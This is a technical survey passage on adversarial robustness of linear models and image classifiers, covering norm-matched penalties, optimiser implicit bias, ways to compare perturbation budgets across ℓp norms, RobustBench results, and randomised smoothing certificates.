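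Vilucchio and colleagues find the three numbers by solving eight scalar equations iteratively, without training any classifier. Their proof uses a comparison theorem by Gordon to replace the random n × d input matrix with two random vectors. They check the predictions by training classifiers with logistic loss at d = 1,000, using ten random seeds per setting.

They compared ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ3 penalties under an ℓ∞ attack with κ = 0.2, which at d = 1,000 changes each coordinate by about 0.006. They tuned λ separately for each penalty. The ℓ1 penalty, whose norm is dual to ℓ∞, gave the lowest robust error when n/d was small. Across a grid of attack budgets and sample sizes, ℓ1 did better than ℓ2 where data were scarce and the budget was large.

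The advantage comes from the boundary error. As n/d tends to 0, the standard error approaches 1/2 for every penalty, but the boundary error vanishes only for ℓ1. The other penalties leave the classifier with a robust error above 1/2, which is worse than always predicting the same label. The ℓ1 penalty brings the robust error down to 1/2 in this limit, which is still no better than guessing, so it is useful in practice only at moderate n/d, where the classifier has learned something. The explanation for the limit relies on power laws fitted to numerical solutions of the equations rather than a proof.

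With n = d and an ℓ∞ attack, Vilucchio and colleagues tried 50 values of the exponent r at each of ten budgets. The best r moved smoothly from 2 towards 1 as the budget grew, so at intermediate budgets a value between 1 and 2 did better than either. They expected r = 2 to do well without an adversary because the inputs are Gaussian. Under ℓ2 and ℓ3/2 attacks, with n = d/10, the best r approached 2 and 3 respectively. These are the dual exponents of the attack norms, so sparsity alone does not explain the ℓ∞ result.

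The inputs in this model are dense, since every coordinate of a Gaussian vector is active. Vilucchio and colleagues cite evidence that many other high-dimensional distributions behave the same way, but the sparse-input cases in the previous section suggest very sparse inputs may not.

### Penalties for ellipsoids

For an attack bounded by δᵀAδ ≤ ε², the matching penalty is proportional to wᵀA⁻¹w, the square of the dual norm. Vilucchio and colleagues derive exact limits for this case too, with any penalty wᵀMw for which A, M and the covariances of the inputs and of w₀ share the same eigenvectors. (Their theorem prints A in the formula for the third summary number, where the dual norm requires A⁻¹. Their appendix on Rademacher complexity uses the correct matrix.)

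Their test has two equal blocks of features. The diagonal entries of A are 1 in the first block and 2.5 in the second, up to a common scaling, so the adversary can move a single feature about 1.6 times as far in the first block. Inputs and true weights have the same variance in both blocks. They tried A, I and A⁻¹ as penalty matrices. A⁻¹ gave the lowest robust error, and the gaps grew with the perturbation budget. The A⁻¹ penalty weights squared coefficients 2.5 times as heavily in the first block, where the features are more exposed.

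A Rademacher bound offers a possible explanation. If A and M have eigenvalues aᵢ and mᵢ, the bound's adversarial term is proportional to the largest value of 1/√(aᵢmᵢ). For a fixed sum of the mᵢ, this is smallest when all the products aᵢmᵢ are equal, so M is proportional to A⁻¹. With each M scaled to have an average entry of 1, the factor in this example is 1.32 for A, 1 for I and 0.84 for A⁻¹. The calculation uses the same upper limit for each penalty, but the true weights may need a higher limit under some penalties than others. The experiment avoids this problem by measuring the error directly, but it covers only one attack matrix and three penalties.

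### The optimiser as a hidden penalty

Many training methods use no explicit penalty. If some linear classifier is correct on every allowed perturbation of every training example, scaling up its weights drives the worst-case exponential or logistic loss towards zero. Usually many such robust separators exist, and the optimiser's implicit bias determines which direction the weights approach.

Steepest descent in the ℓr norm takes the step of a given ℓr length that most reduces the first-order approximation of the loss. Finding that step is the same calculation as finding the worst perturbation of a linear score. Steepest descent is ordinary gradient descent when r = 2. When r = 1 it is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry, and when r = ∞ it is sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount.

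Tsilivis and colleagues analyse this family for linear models with exponential loss, ℓp attacks and robustly separable data, in the limit of infinitely small steps. From any starting point, the smallest robust margin divided by ‖w‖_r tends to its largest possible value. The weights therefore approach, in direction, a solution of

$$\min_w\|w\|_r\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w\cdot x_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_q\ge1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

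The proof compares the loss L with the length of the path that the weights follow. Let m be the largest robust margin that any vector of ℓr norm 1 achieves on the training set. Since L is a sum of exponentials, the smallest robust margin is always at least ln(1/L). By duality, ln(1/L) grows at least m times as fast as the weights move in ℓr norm. The path is at least as long as the straight line from the starting point to w, so the smallest robust margin eventually gets close to m‖w‖_r, which is the largest value that the definition of m allows.

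Gradient descent thus approaches the robust separator with the smallest ℓ2 norm, whatever norm the attack uses. The attack still affects the result through the constraints. Equivalently, one can minimise ‖w‖_r + λ‖w‖_q subject to ordinary margins of at least 1, where the optimiser determines r, the attack determines q, and λ grows with ε.

A training set with the single example x = (2, 1) and label +1 shows both influences. The table gives the limiting direction of w under ℓ∞ attacks, scaled so that the first weight is 1.

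| Optimiser | ε = 0 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent (ℓ1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Gradient descent (ℓ2) | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.41) | (1, 0) |
| Sign descent (ℓ∞) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

At ε = 1.5 the adversary can reverse the sign of the second feature, so every optimiser ignores it. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the largest budget at which the data remain robustly separable. At that budget no separator has a positive robust margin, so all of them solve the problem equally well and the optimiser's norm no longer matters.

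### Coordinate descent and diagonal networks

To test the theory, Tsilivis and colleagues trained linear classifiers in 512 dimensions against ℓ∞ attacks. For each training set, they estimated the largest perturbation budget at which the data stayed separable, then trained at fractions of it. They compared gradient descent, the ℓ2 method from the previous section, with coordinate descent, one of the ℓ1 methods. Coordinate descent's average advantage grew as the budget rose from zero to a quarter of the maximum. Nearer the maximum, the two methods must give increasingly similar results.

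The argument that all solutions coincide applies only to classifiers that robustly separate all the training data. Vilucchio and colleagues use an explicit penalty with a tuned coefficient λ, so their classifier does not have to do this. Their finding that the choice of penalty matters more as budgets grow therefore need not conflict with the argument.

Matching the norm can also reduce standard accuracy. With dense data and a perturbation budget of half the maximum, coordinate descent had a smaller gap than gradient descent between training and test accuracy under attack, but a larger gap on unaltered inputs.

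Reparametrising the linear model can give gradient descent itself an ℓ1 bias. A diagonal network sets each weight to wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² and trains u and v. It can represent the same classifiers as an ordinary linear model. Gradient descent tends to keep ‖u‖₂² + ‖v‖₂² small. For a given w, this sum is smallest when one of each pair uᵢ and vᵢ is zero and the other has magnitude √|wᵢ|, and it then equals ‖w‖₁. In the experiments, diagonal networks shared coordinate descent's advantage on dense inputs. The theory is slightly weaker here, since it proves convergence only to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum. Tsilivis and colleagues believe that this point is the global minimum.

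### Deep networks

Changing the parametrisation changed the bias of gradient descent from ℓ2 to ℓ1 without changing what the model can express. In a deep network, the relation between the optimiser's norm and the effective norm on the inputs is generally unknown, so the linear theory does not identify the right optimiser.

Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent with sign descent on MNIST under ℓ∞ attacks. They chose sign descent because other forms of steepest descent are harder to use with networks. Coordinate descent, for example, changes one parameter at a time, which is impractical for large models. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on small random subsets of the data to distinguish the digits 2 and 7. Without an adversary, the two optimisers had similar test accuracy. At ε = 0.2, both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but sign descent's robust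 accuracy on test images was 4.11 percentage points higher, averaged over three seeds. Sign descent also avoided robust overfitting, in which robust test error rises late in training while robust training error keeps falling.

In a linear model, sign descent favours a small ℓ∞ norm, whereas the dual norm for this attack is ℓ1, so the theory would predict that sign descent does worse than gradient descent. Sign descent did do worse for convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, and the gap was larger with fewer training images or larger perturbation budgets. These results show that the choice of optimiser can matter more under attack than without one, at least on small training sets, but they do not establish that matching the optimiser's norm to the attack helps a deep network. The experiments also used MNIST, which is a much easier problem than CIFAR-10.

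### Step sizes and the course of training

In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) study full-batch gradient descent on linear models with logistic loss and robustly separable data, mainly under ℓ∞ attacks. They prove that for any constant step size, the weights converge in direction to the robust separator with the smallest ℓ2 norm, and they state that this result extends to every ℓp attack. By their account, an earlier proof from 2020 needed steps exponentially small in √d. Larger steps therefore do not remove the mismatch between gradient descent and an ℓ∞ attack.

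After t steps, the distance between the unit vector along w and its limit is at most of order ln ln t / ln t. Feng and Paudice also construct a dataset of two examples for which the distance divided by this rate tends to 1. The rate falls slowly, from about 0.19 after a million steps to 0.12 after a trillion. A distance of 0.19 corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees, so w may still be well short of its limiting direction after a realistic number of steps.

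In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, the loss eventually falls at every step, and a suitably large step size can reduce it to order 1/T² after T steps, up to logarithmic factors. Feng and Paudice prove that neither property holds in general under ℓ∞ attacks. For any ε between 0 and 2 and any T above 64/ε, they construct a dataset on which the loss after T steps exceeds a positive constant that depends only on ε, whatever the step size. If training continues, the loss rises infinitely often.

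The dataset is a single example with one coordinate equal to 2 and 16T⁴ coordinates equal to 1/(4T²). The adversary can erase all the small features, so their best weights are zero. But the slope of the adversary's term ε‖w‖₁ does not shrink as the weights approach zero, so gradient descent keeps pushing the small weights back and forth across it. Each small weight adds little to ‖w‖₁, but together they outweigh the progress on the large coordinate. For T = 100, the example needs 1.6 billion small coordinates. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every dataset at once, but on any fixed robustly separable dataset the loss still falls roughly like 1/t.

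Feng and Paudice also trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and tracked sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters, holding the adversarial examples fixed for each measurement. In ordinary training with step size η, sharpness typically rises and then oscillates around 2/η. In adversarial training, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, it rose and then oscillated with a downward trend. Small random perturbations of the training images did not produce this trend. Feng and Paudice prove a similar contrast in a two-parameter model, whose final sharpness is close to 2/η without an adversary and only of order η + ε² with one.

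For ℓ2 attacks, gradient descent's norm matches the dual norm, but the adversary still changes the dynamics. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studies stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once, on data from two Gaussian classes whose covariances may differ but must share eigenvectors. Over a number of steps proportional to d, the adversarial risk stays close to a deterministic curve that can be computed from a system of differential equations. The deviation is of order d^(−a) for any a below 1/2, provided the weights stay bounded and away from points where the risk is not smooth.

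The clearest results concern squared loss with inputs from a single Gaussian class. The formula for average risk given earlier explains them. Without label noise, let s be the standard deviation of the residual and let c = √(2/π). Half the gradient of the adversarial risk is then

$$\Big(1+c\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\|w\|_2}{s}\Big)\Sigma(w-w_0)+\Big(\varepsilon^2+c\,\varepsilon\,\frac{s}{\|w\|_2}\Big)w.$$

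The vector Σ(w − w₀) is the gradient for ordinary least squares, so the factor in front of it effectively changes the step size. The term in w acts as a ridge penalty. Both depend on the ratio ‖w‖₂/s, which Sabelli identifies as the quantity that governs the dynamics. Sabelli proves that, up to constants independent of dimension, the risk evolves as it would under ordinary stochastic gradient descent with this adaptive step size and ridge penalty. If the ratio converges, the limiting weights solve a ridge regression problem.

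With ε = 0.1 and ‖w‖₂ = 1, the step-size factor is 1.08 when s = 1 and about 9 when s = 0.01, so a step that is safe early in training can be too large near a good fit. Sabelli proves that no constant step size guarantees that every step brings the weights closer to the adversarial optimum. For ordinary least squares without noise, a small enough constant step size does guarantee this.

### When the attack norm is unknown

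Matching a penalty or optimiser to the attack requires knowing the attack. With the single example x = (2, 1) and ordinary training (ε = 0), the three optimisers produce different distances to the decision boundary:

| Optimiser | Direction of w | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Gradient descent | (1, 0.5) | 2.50 | 2.24 | 1.67 |
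| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 3.00 | 2.12 | 1.50 |

Each optimiser gives the largest distance for the attack whose dual norm it minimises. Coordinate descent is the right choice against ℓ∞, but its distance against ℓ1 is a third below the best possible. Gradient descent is a sixth below the best possible distance against either attack, so in this example it is a reasonable compromise for a defender who does not know which attack to expect.

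A defender who can list the possible attack sets Bⱼ and their budgets εⱼ can penalise the largest of the values εⱼ‖w‖_{Bⱼ*} instead of guessing which attack to expect. This maximum is the most an adversary using any one of the sets can lower a linear score, so it is the natural penalty by the same reasoning as for a single attack. It is a norm if each set is bounded and absorbing. Neither Vilucchio and colleagues nor Tsilivis and colleagues tested such a penalty, and their experiments used the same attack norm in training and testing.

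## Comparing budgets across norms, and what neural networks show

An experiment that trains a model in one norm and tests it in another needs a budget for each, because the same ε allows different amounts of change in different norms. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, while an ℓ2 adversary with the same ε can shift all the colour values at once by only about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Any claim that networks resist perturbations in one norm better than in another therefore depends on how the researcher matched the budgets.

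### How the balls fit inside each other

For a vector δ with d entries, Σδᵢ² is at most d times the largest δᵢ², so ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d‖δ‖∞. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the magnitudes |δᵢ| and a vector of ones, gives ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d‖δ‖₂. Both are equalities when all entries have the same magnitude. In the other direction, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁, with equality when only one entry is non-zero. For any exponents p < s, the general form is

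$$\|\delta\|_s\le\|\delta\|_p\le d^{\,1/p-1/s}\,\|\delta\|_s.$$

The smallest ℓ2 ball around an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε has radius √d·ε, and the largest ℓ∞ ball inside an ℓ2 ball of radius R has radius R/√d. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.4. The table applies these formulas to the two leaderboard budgets and to the ℓ1 budget of 12 that *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses alongside them.

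| Threat model | Largest ℓ2 ball inside | Largest ℓ∞ ball inside | Greatest ℓ2 length allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, ε = 12 | 0.22 | 1.0/255 | 12 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 0.031 | 8/255 | 1.74 |

(Because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the greatest length in the ℓ1 row is really √12 ≈ 3.5, from twelve values that each move across the whole range.)

None of these three sets contains another. The ℓ∞ adversary can produce perturbations whose ℓ2 norm is over three times the ℓ2 budget, while the ℓ2 adversary can change a single value by 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. The average accuracies on the leaderboard fit Bunzel's description of the ℓ2 budget as the weaker threat, but a particular network can still be less accurate under the ℓ2 attack.

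The factor √d also grows with resolution. An ImageNet photograph at the usual input size has about 150,000 values, so √d is about 388. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 therefore allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 6.1, about twice the ℓ2 budget of 3 that Scionis and colleagues use.

Theorists use the same inequalities to carry a result from one norm to another, but this can make a bound much looser. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies images made of patches, one of which carries a signal μ. Its bound on robust error for an ℓ2 budget τ per patch contains the factor (1 − τ/‖μ‖₂)² in a negative exponent. Replacing τ with t√d, where d is now the dimension of a patch, extends the bound to an ℓ∞ budget t. The factor then falls to zero at t = ‖μ‖₂/√d, which makes the bound useless. But if the signal lies in a single coordinate,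 an ℓ∞ adversary with that budget can change it by at most a fraction 1/√d of its size.

### Budgets relative to the size of an input

We can match budgets by comparing each with the typical size of an input in the same norm. In their follow-up paper on linear regression, Scetbon and Dohmatob call an attack "genuinely small" if the ratio of ε to the average norm of an input tends to zero as d grows. For Gaussian inputs with Σ = I, the average ℓ2 norm is about √d, so even an ℓ2 budget of √(d/log d) meets this definition.

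Suppose the colour values of a CIFAR-10 image are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are then about 1536, 32 and 1. The usual budgets are 0.8%, 1.6% and 3.1% of these norms, so the percentages differ by at most a factor of four. But they depend on an arbitrary choice of origin. Measuring the colour values from mid-grey instead of black halves all three norms and doubles the percentages without changing the attacks.

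A more serious problem is that the size of an input is a poor guide to how much of it matters for the prediction. Take linear regression with Σ = I/d and d = 10,000, so inputs have length about 1. Let the true weights w₀ consist of 100 ones and 9,900 zeros, without label noise. An ℓ2 adversary with ε = 0.1, about a tenth of the input's length, gives the true model an adversarial risk of ε²‖w₀‖₂² = 1, which is 100 times the risk of a model that always predicts 0. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that in problems of this kind, every linear model that explains a fixed share of the variation in y has an adversarial risk of the same order as the true model's.

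### Budgets that do equal damage

A researcher can instead raise ε in each norm until the attack does a chosen amount of harm. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) did this in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* to study how perturbations change as p moves from 1 to 2. They attacked nine image classifiers (five convolutional networks and four transformers) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a dataset of flower photographs and a dataset of German traffic signs. For each combination of model, dataset and p, they chose the ε at which accuracy fell to a third of its value on unaltered images.

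They then measured how sparse and smooth the perturbations were. Two sparsity measures captured how concentrated the total change was in a few values, and three smoothness measures captured how closely a perturbation matched a blurred or locally linear version of itself. They rescaled all five measures to run from 0 to 1 and looked for the p that maximized the lowest of them. The best values of p were mostly between 1.3 and 1.5. Convolutional networks clustered around 1.3, while transformers usually had higher values and varied more.

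The rescaling partly explains why the optimum falls strictly between 1 and 2. If sparsity is lowest at one end of the range and smoothness is lowest at the other, both ends score near 0, so some value in between must score higher. The exact location of the best value and how it differs between architectures are more informative.

Duhme and colleagues also found an unexpected peak in sparsity near p = 1.3. Against a linear score, the worst perturbation becomes steadily more concentrated as p falls towards 1. They attribute the peak mainly to a change of algorithm, because they used one attack at p = 1 and another for every larger p, and the attack at p = 1 gave less sparse perturbations than the other did at p = 1.01. But a switch between p = 1 and p = 1.01 cannot by itself explain a peak near 1.3. The limits on pixel values may contribute, because a perturbation that has pushed one pixel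 to its limit must spread to others.

Equal-damage budgets are useful for comparing the form of perturbations, but not for comparing how dangerous the norms are, because they make robust accuracy the same in every norm. They also change whenever the model or the attack changes. Duhme and colleagues repeated the study on networks they had adversarially trained with p drawn at random between 1 and 2. Attacks with p near 1 then had to alter a much larger share of the pixels to do the same damage, almost the whole image for some transformers.

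### The distance at which the true label changes

Robust error assumes that no allowed perturbation changes the correct answer, which suggests a budget just small enough to make this true. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, build the condition into the definition. They take a reference classifier g, such as a human viewer, and count a perturbation as adversarial only if g gives x + δ the same label as x. The adversarial risk of f becomes

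$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\substack{\|\delta\|_B\le\varepsilon\\ g(x+\delta)=g(x)}}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\ne g(x)\}-\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\ne g(x)\}\Big].$$

If g has the lowest possible standard error, choosing f = g minimises both this risk and the standard error. The risk is zero because f agrees with g on every input the adversary can choose. Under this definition, there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness for any norm or budget.

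The usual definition can also avoid the trade-off if the data have a margin. Suggala and colleagues require that some classifier with the lowest standard error almost never changes its prediction within ε of a random input. They tested this on two squares of side 2 with a gap of 2 between them, where 70% of the points in one square had the label +1 and 70% of those in the other had −1. They used 100,000 samples to train linear classifiers against ℓ∞ attacks. The standard error stayed at its minimum of 0.3 up to ε = 1, where the squares, each enlarged by ε, meet. It could rise beyond that.

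They also prove that without a margin the best classifiers for standard error stop being optimal, but only for a sufficiently large weight λ in the objective

$$R_{\mathrm{std}}(f)+\lambda\big(R_{B,\varepsilon}(f)-R_{\mathrm{std}}(f)\big).$$

Robust error is the case λ = 1. A large λ favors classifiers that give every input the same label, since the adversary cannot change their output. The theorem therefore does not establish a trade-off at λ = 1. Two Gaussian classes with Σ = I have no margin at any positive budget, yet Fisher's discriminant has the lowest standard error and the lowest robust error under ℓ2 attacks.

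The new definition does not make ordinary training safe either. Suggala and colleagues start from the best classifier for two Gaussian classes whose means differ in only a few features, and add tiny weights to the many irrelevant ones. If the mean has length 3 and there are 10,000 irrelevant features, each with weight 0.01 or −0.01, the standard classification error rises only from 0.0013 to 0.0022. But an ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.18 can then shift the score by 18, twice its average size, by changing only the irrelevant features. This flips nearly every prediction without changing any true label. An ℓ2 adversary attacking the same features needs a budget of 18 to shift the score as far.

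Setting ε by the true label requires knowing where that label changes. Suggala and colleagues cite a user study suggesting that CIFAR-10 has no margin at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, about three times the usual one. They leave open whether it has a margin at the usual budgets. A budget set this way in one norm also may not determine the budget in another, because the conversion depends on the orientation of the true boundary. If the boundary is flat and perpendicular to a coordinate axis, its ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances from an input are equal, but if it is perpendicular to the diagonal (1, …, 1), the ℓ2 distance is √d times the ℓ∞ distance.

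### Label-preserving attacks on linear classifiers

For linear classifiers, one can calculate how much error an adversary can still cause when the attack must not change the true label. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) defines an attack as consistent if it flips the model's prediction but leaves the true score w₀·x unchanged, where w₀ is the vector of true weights. The perturbation δ must therefore satisfy w₀·δ = 0. This is stricter than preserving the label, which only requires w₀·x to keep its sign, so the resulting error is a lower bound on vulnerability to label-preserving attacks. Ordinary robust error is an upper bound.

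When w₀·δ = 0, subtracting any multiple of w₀ from w leaves w·δ unchanged. The shift in score is then at most ε‖w − νw₀‖_q for every number ν, and by duality the best choice of ν gives the exact maximum. A consistent ℓp attack with budget ε exists, apart from ties, exactly when

$$\varepsilon\,\min_{\nu}\|w-\nu w_0\|_q\ \ge\ |w\cdot x|.$$

An unrestricted attack needs only ε‖w‖_q ≥ |w·x|. If ρ is the ratio of the minimum to ‖w‖_q, a consistent adversary with budget ε has the same effect as an unrestricted one with budget ρε. The ratio is zero if w points in the true direction w₀, and for ℓ2 it is the sine of the angle between w and w₀. For other norms it also depends on how the two vectors lie relative to the axes. The two models below make the same angle with w₀.

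| True weights | Model weights | ρ for ℓ1 | ρ for ℓ2 | ρ for ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The requirement to preserve the true score weakens the ℓ∞ adversary most in the first case and the ℓ1 adversary most in the second.

Consistent attacks, which leave the true score unchanged, are hard to avoid in high dimension. Vilucchio and colleagues consider Gaussian inputs of length about 1 and let d and the number of training examples grow in proportion. The budget at which attacks start to matter falls like d^(−1/q), which is 1/√d for ℓ2 and 1/d for ℓ∞. For ℓ2, a budget of about 1/√d, or 2% of an input's length at d = 3072, is enough to flip half of the model's predictions. Consistent attacks can therefore do serious damage even when they are small relative to the input.

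Scaling the budgets by these powers of d does not make the norms equivalent. Vilucchio and colleagues found higher robust error under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞ at the same scaled budget. For dense Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ, the scaled ℓ2 attack shifts the score by σ times the scaled budget. The ℓ∞ attack shifts it by 0.80 times as much, 0.80 being the mean absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable.

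More training data reduces the problem by bringing w closer to w₀. Consistent error fell faster than ordinary robust error as the number of examples per dimension rose. But when the true weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, no estimator recovers their direction exactly at a fixed ratio of examples to dimensions, so some consistent attacks always remain in this model.

### Robust accuracy under ℓ∞ and ℓ2

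Bunzel's July 2026 survey of the RobustBench leaderboard gives these figures for CIFAR-10:

| | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best robust accuracy | 75.28% | 87.28% |
| Same model on unaltered images | 93.6% | 95.51% |
| Mean robust accuracy of all listed models | 53.44% | 76.36% |
| Mean accuracy on unaltered images | 87.49% | 91.79% |
| Mean loss on unaltered images against ordinary networks of similar design | 7.6 points | 3.5 points |

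The newest model in the survey dates from 2024. The best values on the benchmark's own package page are lower, but the gap between them is similar, at about 11 points. Small changes in protocol also affect these scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested models on a quarter of the test images, without one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and got results about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

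The 12-point gap between the best models reflects the budgets at least as much as the norms, since a larger ℓ2 budget would close it. If a network's true robust accuracy is 87.28% against ℓ2 perturbations of length up to 0.5, it is at least that high against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2.3/255, because the ℓ2 ball contains that ℓ∞ ball. This inclusion does not bound the network's accuracy at 8/255.

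Ranking models at a single budget can also be misleading within one norm. Scionis and colleagues use attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation of each image, which gives robust accuracy at every budget at once. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks they tested changed rank by at least five places as ε varied. They propose comparing the area under each network's curve of robust accuracy against ε with the area under the curve formed by the highest accuracy any tested network reaches at each ε. This removes the need to choose one ε within a norm, but the scores depend on which networks are tested, and they still do not make ℓ2 and ℓ∞ curves comparable.

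Attacks may be closer to optimal in some norms than in others. Scionis and colleagues scored AutoAttack against the best result from a large pool of attacks. A score of 100% means that no attack in the pool did better on any image. AutoAttack's scores average 99.2% for ℓ∞, 97.8% for ℓ1 and 97.1% for ℓ2 over 13 networks. Part of the shortfall may come from their method, because they reconstructed AutoAttack's curve by interpolating linearly between about ten budgets. If the rest is real, published ℓ2 accuracies overstate robustness slightly more than ℓ∞ ones do.

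### How far training in one norm protects in another

The inclusions between norm balls guarantee little transfer of robustness from one norm to another. A network that withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation of size up to 8/255 must also withstand every ℓ2 perturbation of length up to 0.031, but this is only a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget. Experiments are needed to find out whether it withstands larger ℓ2 perturbations.

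Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 networks, of which 12 were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, four against ℓ2, one against ℓ1, two against changes to a limited number of pixels, and one against several norms at once. The network that ranked first under ℓ∞ ranked in the bottom half under the other norms. The ℓ1-trained network ranked near the top under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 but near the bottom under ℓ∞. One likely reason is that training with small ℓ∞ budgets never includes a large change to a single value, whereas an ℓ1 adversary with ε = 12 can move twelve values across their whole range.

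*Auto-ART* (2026) attacked ten models from the leaderboard's ℓ∞ track, whose robust accuracies run from 43.21% to 70.69%, in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. It reports that testing in several norms reveals worst-case failures that testing in one norm misses. How severe these failures look depends heavily on the budgets, which went up to 2.0 for ℓ2, four times the leaderboard's, and up to 10 for ℓ1. The tests used three attack methods for ℓ∞ but only one for ℓ1, so they may understate the models' weakness under ℓ1.

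### The training norm and catastrophic overfitting

The norm can also decide whether cheap adversarial training works at all. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* trained a large CIFAR-10 network on one-step attacks. Under ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, its accuracy against a 50-step attack suddenly collapsed, while under ℓ2 with ε = 32/255 it stayed stable. The paper measures how concentrated the loss gradient g is by the participation ratio

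$$\Big(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\Big)^2,$$

which is k if k entries have equal magnitude and the rest are zero. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign vector is the square root of this ratio divided by d. If about 30 of the 3072 entries dominate equally, the angle is about 84 degrees, so the ℓ∞ step goes almost at right angles to the ℓ2 step. The ratio dropped sharply at the moment of collapse.

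The comparison of norms is weakened by the difference in budgets, since the ℓ2 budget allows a maximum ℓ2 length of 0.125 and the ℓ∞ budget allows 1.74. The experiments with intermediate norms have the same problem. They kept ε at 8/255 while p varied, so the maximum ℓ2 length was 0.031 for p = 2, 0.23 for p = 4 and 1.35 for p = 32. Training with p = 2 or 4 was stable but reached only 20% to 40% accuracy against the 50-step ℓ∞ attack, and training with p of 32 or more eventually collapsed. Either the shape of the perturbation set or its size could explain both results.

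An adaptive method, which picks p for each image and lowers it when the gradient is concentrated, gives better support for the idea. The paper used it to fine-tune an ImageNet network for 15 epochs and tested the result with 50-step ℓ∞ attacks. At ε = 6/255, the plain sign step had a robust accuracy of 0.08%, the better of two methods that add random noise reached 17.12%, and the adaptive method reached 19.79%. At ε = 2/255, where no method collapsed, the plain sign step was slightly ahead, with 38.21% against 37.94%. Lowering p still shortens the step, and the ImageNet comparison doesn't include an ordinary sign step shortened by the same amount.

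### Certificates from random noise

Attacks can only show that a network is less robust than it seems, whereas a certificate proves that no perturbation within some radius changes the prediction. Randomised smoothing produces certificates for networks of any architecture. It makes many copies of x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy, runs the network on them, and returns the most frequent label.

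Suppose the network gives that label to a noisy copy with probability at least p, where p > 1/2. (In this part p is a probability, and the norms appear by name.) An adversary now shifts x by δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on hypothesis tests, the shift does most harm if the network's decision boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to δ. The probability of the label then falls to

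$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below R = σΦ⁻¹(p). In practice p is a lower confidence limit from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds with high probability instead of certainty.

An ℓ2 ball of radius R contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius R/√d, so a certificate for the first also covers the second. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 1.16, which certifies an ℓ∞ budget of 5.3/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.8/255 on ImageNet. Certifying 8/255 on CIFAR-10 at the same p needs R = 1.74 and therefore σ = 0.75, which is three quarters of a pixel's full range. For a given σ, p alone cannot certify a larger ℓ∞ budget than R/√d, because if the network's boundary is a hyperplane whose normal points along a diagonal, an ℓ∞ perturbation of that size reaches the point where the vote is tied.

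Other kinds of noise do not remove the factor √d, as a short argument shows. Let the noise η have any distribution that does not depend on x, and suppose that a label probability of p always certifies the ℓ∞ budget ε. Let v be a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, which has length ε√d, and let Z be the component of η along v. The certificate has to cover a network whose decision depends only on Z. For such a network to keep a majority after a shift by v, and another after a shift by −v, the upper and lower tails of Z that each hold probability 1 − p must lie at least 2ε√d apart. The variance of Z is then at least 2(1 − p)ε²d. For d = 3072 one can choose d corners at right angles to each other, and adding up the variances in those directions gives

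$$\text{average noise variance per coordinate}\ \ge\ 2(1-p)\,\varepsilon^2 d.$$

With ε = 8/255 and p = 0.99, the noise must have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.25 per colour value. Gaussian noise needs 0.75, so a better distribution could reduce this by at most a factor of three at this p, and the required noise would still grow with √d. For an ℓ2 budget R, the same argument gives a bound of 2(1 − p)R², which does not depend on the dimension.

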